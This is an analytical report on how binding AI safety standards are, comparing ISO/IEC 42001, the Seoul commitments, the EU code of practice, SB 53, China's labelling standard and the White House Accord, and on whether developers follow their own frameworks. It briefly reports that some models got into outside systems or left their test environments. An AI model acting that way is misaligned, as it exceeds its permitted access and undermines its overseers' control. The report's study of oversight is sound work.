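The three can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but hardly anyone has authority to rule on a breach. The Sherman Act, an American competition law, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without listing them. It still works as hard law because courts have spent more than a century deciding what counts.

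Abbott and colleagues class technical standards as low in obligation, high in precision and low in delegation. That describes the standard for shipping containers well, but it is a weaker fit for ISO/IEC 42001, which is fairly exact about procedures and records but lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable. A document low on all three dimensions would go in the bottom row of their table, next to spheres of influence and the balance of power.

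The dimensions describe how a rule is built, not whether anyone obeys it. Obedience was left out deliberately, because if it were part of the definition, nobody could ask whether more law-like rules lead to more obedience.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Legislators can give a standard force by citing it. The AI Act gives companies that follow a cited standard a presumption of conformity, while other laws require companies to follow the standard. Legislators must also decide whether to cite a fixed edition or whichever edition is current. US federal regulations may incorporate only a specific edition, so the law can oblige a company to follow a text that the standards committee has already replaced. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, instead offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management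 Framework. This keeps the law current, but it also lets NIST change the effect of a state law by revising a voluntary document.

China makes some standards binding directly by law. Its recommended national standards have the prefix GB/T and its mandatory ones GB, and its Standardization Law forbids companies to sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard.

A government can also make a standard a condition of its contracts. Since 2014, the UK has required suppliers on certain government contracts to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic cybersecurity certificate. No general law requires companies to hold the certificate, but those without it lose that government business. Procurement rules have less influence over a developer that doesn't need government customers.

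Private contracts can be stricter than many laws. The large payment card companies wrote a data security standard, PCI DSS, which binds shops through their contracts with banks. A shop that breaks it may face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Frontier AI has nothing this strong, though the customer who asked Alder for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate made a small start. If the contract obliges Alder to keep the certificate, losing it is a breach, and the customer can claim damages or leave. Insurers can add pressure by charging more when a developer follows no recognised standard, but they must first estimate the risk, which is hard with so few past claims.

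Courts can use a standard even if nobody has agreed to follow it. In a negligence case, they ask whether a company took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence, though not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care involves. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug company partly to blame for two barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

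Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later put the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost *B* is less than the probability *P* of the accident it would prevent, multiplied by the loss *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a $200,000 test would lower the chance of a $50 million accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $500,000, so a company that skips the test is probably careless, even if no standard requires it.

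The threat of liability is weaker for the largest disasters. A company worth $5 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so its expected liability stops growing long before the harm does. The victims would also have to prove that the model caused their loss.

A law can let companies choose their own safety rules but require them to publish those rules. Customers and journalists can then compare companies' rules, and a company's false claim that it follows its own rules may count as deception under consumer law.

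### From a promise at Seoul to a mandatory standard

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The last promise is stronger than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But the commitments are expressly voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody has authority to rule that a company has crossed one.

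California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, legally requires a similar document. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and explain how they take account of national and international standards. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

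If Alder were large enough for SB 53 to apply, it could change "moderate" to "high" in its rule for releasing models, but it would have to publish the change within 30 days and justify it. That would help outsiders judge whether the reason was scientific or commercial. But because a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, the law also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording such as "we will take appropriate measures" to a number.

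China's GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory and exact. It has applied since September 2025, together with a regulation that requires the labels. If a service puts a visible label on a generated image, the text must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side, or 50 pixels on an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels. An inspector can check this in seconds. The standard also requires a hidden label in the file's metadata.

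The line between mandatory and recommended standards is less sharp than their labels suggest. In 2024, the Chinese committee TC260 published security requirements for generative AI services that were formally only guidance, but companies had to assess themselves against them when they registered a service with the authorities. Under the requirements, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer, so a committee can set numerical thresholds if it wants to. However, many of the questions to refuse are politically sensitive, and another country would probably not want to copy the list.

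The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gets its force from the AI Act. A developer may refuse to sign the code, but it must still meet the Act's duties and show how it does so. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the duties for the most advanced models include addressing risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) sets out these powers article by article. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the percentage sets the maximum for companies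 with turnover above €500 million.

The code is more precise than the Act but still needs interpretation. One measure requires providers to give the people responsible for risk "appropriate resources", which include staff, money, information and computing power. Another requires providers to promote a healthy risk culture. DG CNECT interpreted these measures using ordinary legal methods, looking at their wording, context and purpose. Two careful developers could read the same measures and hire very different numbers of people.

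The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In September, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes him as adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

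A small staff holds these strong powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. How strongly the code binds developers will depend partly on whether they expect those 36 people to notice a breach.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

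On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI) signed a voluntary agreement on frontier model safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models got into outside systems or left their test environments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

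The accord's text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
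3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The arrangement resembles financial auditing, and its structure is sensible because three other groups could still catch a fault that the engineers who run a control overlook. But the accord specifies no test, threshold or consequence for a company that fails. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so more detail may follow.

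Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Abbott and colleagues distinguish moral obligations from legal ones because nobody can go to court or demand a legal remedy when a moral obligation is breached. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The signatories and officials seem to disagree about how much more is needed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

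The September text had no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force, the White House announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
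| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt "minimum internal standards" for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The dates make the accord somewhat more precise, since anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. The company must hire the auditor by 31 December, but the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, so a company that tries and fails has kept its word. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is still no penalty for missing a date.

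The "minimum internal standards" are not technical standards in the sense of Guide 2, because each company can apparently write its own. They are also due a month after the auditor is. An auditor who starts on time will have little to audit against and may help the company write the standards, which would be a problem for independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, and gives the example of a firm that judges controls it helped to design. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from such rules, but the criticism is correct.

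### The six instruments compared

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Low: voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Medium: detailed on procedure, with no limit on risk | Low: private auditors can refuse a certificate but can't punish anyone |
| Seoul commitments | Low: a public promise, expressly voluntary | Low: a date for publishing a framework, but companies choose the thresholds | Low: nobody can rule on a breach |
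| EU code of practice | Medium: signing is optional, but the Act's duties are law | Medium: specific measures, with terms such as "appropriate" | High: the AI Office can investigate, order changes and fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its fines |
| SB 53 | High: state law | Medium: exact reporting deadlines, but companies write the safety rules | Medium: the attorney general can sue and courts decide, with a low maximum penalty |
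| GB 45438-2025 | High: services that fail it are illegal | High: specifies the labels, down to the size of the text | High: government agencies enforce it, though with little independent review |
| White House Accord | Low: "morally binding" | Low: layers and dates, but no tests or pass marks | Low: auditors and boards report within the company |

These ratings are judgements, and some could change. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate binds Alder more tightly once a customer's contract depends on it. But the only instrument rated high on all three dimensions concerns labels, which anyone can check by looking at a picture or its metadata. No instrument in the table combines a legal duty, an exact requirement and an enforcer for dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Exact requirements for those risks are hard to write even when legislators are willing to impose a duty.

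Governments and companies may also prefer standards that bind weakly. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that actors often prefer arrangements with weaker obligation, precision or delegation, even though hard law has clear advantages. A company that doesn't know what its next model will be able to do has a good reason to avoid an exact legal promise about it.

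### Force without a published standard

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could control the release of a model without a standard. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

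*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The argument is strong, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably give the government early access, and delay a release if officials ask. It can refuse in theory, but it has to consider how officials might respond.

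The other view is that this is not licensing, because a developer may release a model unless officials intervene, whereas a licensing system requires everyone to get permission first. The order's text supports this, and a single forced withdrawal is little evidence of a system. But a normal licence also comes with published conditions, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal, so developers dealing with the US framework may have some of the burdens of licensing without its protections. In early November the administration was still declining to explain how the framework worked, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

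The June order was high in obligation, because Anthropic had to obey it, but low in precision, at least from the outside, because no published standard specified which capabilities would lead to a withdrawal. Delegation is harder to rate. The Commerce Department had plenty of authority, but it was applying its own government's policy and was not a neutral third party. Abbott and colleagues associate delegation with decision-makers who are constrained by rules and give reasons that apply to similar cases. By that test, the order was not much like law, although it had great force.

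Acting without a standard has an advantage when a danger is new, because a committee might take three years to agree on a test, and the model would be obsolete by then. But other developers can't tell from the intervention what to change in their own models, and the public can't tell whether the decision was about safety or something else. Officials may have good security reasons to keep some details secret, but they could still publish the general criteria.

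The June events may also explain why six companies would take a "morally binding" accord seriously. They know that the government can act against them as well as criticize them. If that is their reason, part of the accord's force comes from the government's power to act rather than from the accord's text.

### Vague but enforced, or precise but voluntary?

A vague rule can constrain people more than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of a road where drivers normally do 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 changes nothing, but a sign that says "drive slowly" brings them down to 40 if they take it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. Similarly, an exact safety test that every current model passes doesn't change what developers do, while a general duty to reduce serious risks might.

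Enforcement matters for a simple financial reason. Take a developer with a turnover of €10 billion that is considering a €2 million test. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is €300 million. If skipping the test raises the chance of that fine by more than about 0.7 percentage points, the test is worth paying for:

$$\frac{2}{300} \approx 0.0067$$

SB 53 caps the fine for a single violation at $1 million, so the fine alone would not justify the test even if the developer were certain to be caught, though bad publicity might. A voluntary standard carries no fine, but it can still be the strongest of the three if customers insist on it. If skipping the test creates a 50% chance of losing a contract that brings in €20 million of profit, the expected loss is €10 million.

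Customers are more likely to insist on some kinds of safety than others. A bank has a direct interest in whether its suppliers protect card numbers. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether a model helps strangers make weapons, since most of the harm would fall on other people. For risks like this, a vague rule with a capable enforcer should usually constrain developers more than a precise voluntary standard.

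The enforcer of a standard has to be able to recognise a breach. Otherwise developers will interpret the rule for themselves, and they have an interest in a lenient reading. A vague rule can also lead developers to spend on lobbyists instead of safety engineers, because lobbyists may be better value when nobody knows what will satisfy the officials.

An enforcer can make vague rules more precise by deciding cases, as the courts did with the Sherman Act. It must publish its decisions with reasons, so that other companies can learn something from each case about how it will decide the next. The AI Office could build such a record by publishing its objections to developers' safety measures. The June withdrawal left developers with much less information to work from.

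Legislators can combine exact rules with general ones. European competition law explicitly bans price-fixing, which its drafters foresaw, and adds a general ban on agreements that distort competition to cover cases they could not foresee. An AI law could similarly set exact rules for incident reports, logs and the independence of auditors, and add a general duty on dangerous capabilities for a well-staffed regulator to interpret. The exact rules could refer to technical standards straight away, but the regulator would have to rely on its own judgement to apply the general duty until better tests existed.

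## Whether AI developers follow the standards they accept

A company adopts a standard when it decides to use it, and conforms when it does what the standard requires. The standard has an effect if the company's products then cause less harm than they otherwise would have. Evidence of adoption is not evidence of conformity, and neither is evidence of an effect. Alder adopted ISO/IEC 42001 when its managers decided to seek a certificate, and its auditors later found that it conformed. But if its scientists would have run the same biology test anyway, the standard didn't make Alder-1 any safer.

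Most research on AI developers is about what they adopt and the visible signs that they conform to it. It covers public commitments and frontier safety frameworks more than formal standards.

### The incentive to leave safety to others

Suppose a connection standard costs Alder and its competitor Birch $2 million each and brings each of them $10 million in sales, but only if both adopt it. A safety test costs $10 million and is worth $6 million to each company, whichever one runs it, because an accident at either would drive customers away from both. Alder's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, is then:

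| | Both adopt | Only Alder | Only Birch | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection standard | +8 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety test | +2 | −4 | +6 | 0 |

Once Birch adopts the connection standard, Alder gains $8 million by doing the same. But Alder is $4 million better off skipping the safety test, whatever Birch does. Birch is in the same position, so neither tests, even though both would gain if both did. The table leaves out the public's losses from an accident, which make the test more worthwhile for society but don't change either company's calculation.

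Real developers have other reasons to test, including liability, reputation and staff who care about the result. But the basic problem remains. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that whoever slows down bears the burden of caution, while many others share the benefits. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute enough money to avert a shared disaster. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Similarly, AI developers don't know where the danger begins or what their competitors will do when they reach it.

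Developers would have more reason to follow standards if customers insisted on certificates. A dominant retailer can make its suppliers get certified because they depend on its business. Roberts and Ziosi point out that this power is more diffuse in AI, because developers sell the same model to customers in many industries. A hospital, a bank and a games studio might all use Alder-1 without any of them being important enough to dictate its safety tests. Certificates also lose value as models change. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor known for refusing certificates may lose clients to a more lenient one.

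ISO/IEC 42001 has done better than most international AI standards, and Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic as one of its users. Public data is lacking, so a count of certified frontier developers would have to rely largely on the companies' own announcements.

### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

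A company may score zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Companies also have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft disclosed enough to get two-thirds of the marks for model-weight security, so others could probably disclose more.

High scores can mislead too. The companies did best on marking and tracing AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them didn't make models that generate either and so had nothing to mark. The others averaged 84%.

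The commitments were also vague. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 76% of the time. Two people who each awarded points at random 53% of the time would agree on about half:

$$0.53^2 + 0.47^2 \approx 0.50$$

The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion, but another team might have settled some of them differently.

The study doesn't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices fitted the commitments better even before they signed, which would explain part of that group's higher score.

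The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a safety framework. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published one. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework without its help, but publication doesn't show whether the other twelve follow theirs.

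The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on a much wider range of practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts assessed nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas. They considered company documents, press reports and benchmark results up to 3 June, and a survey that five of the companies answered. The previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, covered eight companies.

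| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Small changes between the two editions may not mean much, because the institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators. xAI didn't answer the survey this time, so part of its fall may reflect missing information.

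Some indicators behind the overall grade cover things that no technical standard requires, such as endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until it is safe, so the grade doesn't measure conformity. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several panel members have strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

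These objections matter less for some of the specific findings, which are useful even to a reader who rejects the panel's general outlook. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that no company ran a controlled trial to test whether the flagship model that was assessed helps people cause harm, and that almost none obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

### Disputes over California's law

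SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Two disputes in 2026 began when a watchdog read documents that OpenAI had published.

The first concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, the first model OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. Fortune (2026) reports that the company admitted the wording was "ambiguous", but that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group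 Encode thought it was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

The second dispute is about a document OpenAI published in May to meet new legal requirements. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers, including loss of control, and assigning a risk tier for each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the published safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

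Outsiders can see that the reports omit the tiers, but they can't tell whether OpenAI assigned them internally. If it did, the dispute is about what it had to publish; otherwise, it seems to have skipped a step in its own rules. The allegations come from a watchdog and are not findings by the attorney general, but they show how much a compliance dispute can depend on facts only the company knows.

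This problem is worse for models that only a developer's own staff use, which SB 53 also covers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate these models' risks if nobody outside can check, but argues that the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators can use the developer's written reports if a claim later proves false. This is a reasonable point about outright lies, but a written record deters them less if the truth is unlikely to come out.

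*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while letting companies design their own safety practices. It also concludes that the state needs more capacity for independent evaluation and must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. There is less public evidence about whether developers follow the EU code, under which they send framework updates to the AI Office.

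### When developers rewrite their own rules

A developer that is about to break its own rule can change the rule instead, so outsiders need to know both what changed and whether the developer follows the current version.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through twelve revisions. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The share falls to about 48% of all material changes if the 173 new commitments are included. Neither percentage measures the overall effect on safety, because some commitments matter more than others, and a new promise to publish a summary doesn't make up for the loss of a promise to pause.

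Zhu also compared each change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Readers could not identify 64% of the changes from these accounts on a strict reading, or 30% if a mention of the general type of change was enough. Companies did not identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

Some of the changes that developers didn't identify are important. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates" while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling external research and government access. Its revised framework left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and the twelve-item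 changelog didn't mention the change.

The study's main weakness is that only Zhu and several language models checked the coding. The models were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, whose framework was in the sample. Their coding often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The finding about the direction of changes is more secure. In a sample where Zhu coded 85% of changes as weakening, two other Claude models coded 77% and 78% that way.

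The most disputed revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing on its own if it could not meet its safety requirements. It now commits only to considering a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. Zhu counts 56 commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or moved, four that it strengthened and 26 new ones. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but Zhu found that the explanation did not list the individual changes.

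The case for the revision is that a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. In the table above, that developer would be the only company paying for the test. Critics reply that if every developer relaxes its rules when others don't follow them, all will end up with weak rules. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

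A company's promise to stop even if its competitors continued was likely to come under pressure, but a condition that can only lower a company's obligations doesn't help developers cooperate. It would be more useful if each company also promised to stop when the others did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive have expressed support for a joint pause, but according to the institute they haven't defined what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide.

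Some revisions strengthened companies' commitments overall. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and weakened only 11, and Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law lets developers keep flexibility in how they implement their safety measures. That flexibility is easier to defend when outsiders can follow the changes. SB 53 requires developers to justify changes, and the EU code requires them to explain how and why a framework changed, but general descriptions could satisfy both. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of most of its revisions, though not of version 3.0.

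### Letting outsiders in

Auditors could settle many of these factual disputes if companies gave them enough access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. The audits would cover whole companies, including models used only internally.

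The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. The second is the near-term goal for the leading companies, and would let auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, so even a good audit today might miss it.

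To make auditors less dependent on the companies that choose and pay them, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for other ways to pay auditors, and for a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Each audit finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. That would be a clear improvement on a certificate that remains valid after the developer has replaced the model. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do such audits and would benefit from more demand, but they also have practical experience of the obstacles.

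Two developers have since given outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from the evaluation organisation METR would have access similar to employees'. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
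| Scope | Employee-like access for METR; less for other evaluators | Each organisation works within an agreed scope |
| Publication | No veto over METR's reports, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions; other evaluators have more limited rights | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside banks. Their access is similar but their power is not, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order changes, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, but a serious problem may fall outside what any of them has agreed to assess. Redactions can protect real secrets, but they also make a report harder to judge. An assessor could at least state whether the removed material affected its conclusions.

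OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A model could already have caused harm inside the company by then. Assessors who work at the company continuously could begin testing earlier, if their agreements allow it.

### What an auditor can certify without agreed criteria

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until the end of December to hire outside auditors, who will have few agreed criteria to apply. At Alder, an auditor could check whether the biology test took place, which harness the scientists used and whether any of them disagreed with the result. The auditor could also check whether Alder followed its own framework, but couldn't certify that Alder-1 is safe enough to release, because there is no agreed limit on risk.

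Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria, not just confirm the company's. This would make audits more demanding, but two competent auditors might then reach opposite verdicts on the same model, and Alder could hire the more lenient one. Auditors could reduce this problem by publishing their criteria before they see any results and by reporting the facts separately from their judgements. They should also read earlier versions of a company's framework. Otherwise, Zhu warns, they will treat any framework that was weakened without announcement as the normal starting point.

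Auditors could also look for evidence that a framework has any effect by recording each time it led a company to delay, change or cancel a release. If Alder's rules had never altered a decision in ten releases, its models might have been well within the limits, or its managers might have been ignoring the rules. An auditor who could read the minutes and interview the scientists could probably find out which.

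## Why standards bind weakly between countries

Even a thorough audit of Alder would have little force abroad unless other governments chose to accept it. There is no world legislature to turn a standard into law. Trade agreements come closest to imposing a general duty to use international standards, but governments wrote that duty to remove trade barriers, so a country can meet it fully without adopting any AI safety rules.

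### The duty in trade law

Every member of the World Trade Organization has accepted the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, in force since 1995. Under Article 2.4, a government writing a technical regulation (a mandatory rule for products) must use the relevant international standards "as a basis" if they exist or are nearly finished. It may depart from them where they would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective, such as national security or the protection of health. The article lists climate, geography and technological problems as possible reasons, but governments may rely on others.

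If a government's rule follows an international standard and another member complains, the rule is initially presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that departs from the standard doesn't need anyone's permission, but if its rule may significantly affect trade, it must notify other members of the draft and consider their comments.

The exception has limits. The EU allowed companies to use the name "sardines" only for a European species, although an international food standard allowed names such as "Pacific sardines" for others. Peru challenged the EU's rule and won in 2002, but it had to prove that the standard would have served the EU's aims, which was feasible for fish labels. To prove the same for an AI standard, a country would need evidence that following it makes AI systems safe enough for another country's law, and there is very little such evidence.

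It is also unclear which documents the duty covers, because Article 2.4 doesn't define "relevant international standards", as Dalmia points out in *‘Relevant’, ‘International’, and ‘Standards’ Under the Technical Barriers to Trade Agreement*. In a 2012 case about labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, ruled that a standard wasn't international because countries could join the organisation behind it only by invitation. On that reasoning, an ISO/IEC standard probably qualifies, but a test written by an industry consortium or one country's AI safety institute doesn't. If standards bodies leave detailed tests to such organisations, as Roberts and Ziosi recommend, trade law will cover the general standard but not the test.

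These rules fit AI poorly. The Korean trade official 고 (2026) explains in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that negotiators designed the agreement for physical goods that stay the same after sale, whereas AI changes and is partly a service. The WTO has a separate agreement on services, but its rules on standards are weaker. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the AI Act's bans on certain systems could conflict with both agreements.

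Governments mostly raise complaints with one another in a committee instead of bringing formal disputes. Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, counts 886 specific concerns by late 2025, but only 57 formal disputes involving the agreement, of which 11 led to findings under it. A government that loses a dispute can also leave it unresolved by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions. The EU and China have agreed on a substitute for appeals between themselves, so this loophole matters more in disputes with the United States.

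China raised the AI Act in the committee, initially making eight points, including that the definition of an AI system was too broad. The EU explained its choices, but Lachmann finds little sign that China's suggestions influenced the law, and the final definition is still broad. China has been equally firm about its own Cybersecurity Law, which other members raised 26 times between 2017 and November 2025.

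### The EU's decision to write its own standards

The EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in 2021, according to Locks (2023). The European Commission states a preference for international standards in its *General FAQ*.

But the international standards did not fit the EU's AI Act well. One problem was the definition of risk, which counted against ISO/IEC 42001. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes others. Documents that contain only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity, because they set no requirements for a company to meet. Existing standards also don't address many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI.

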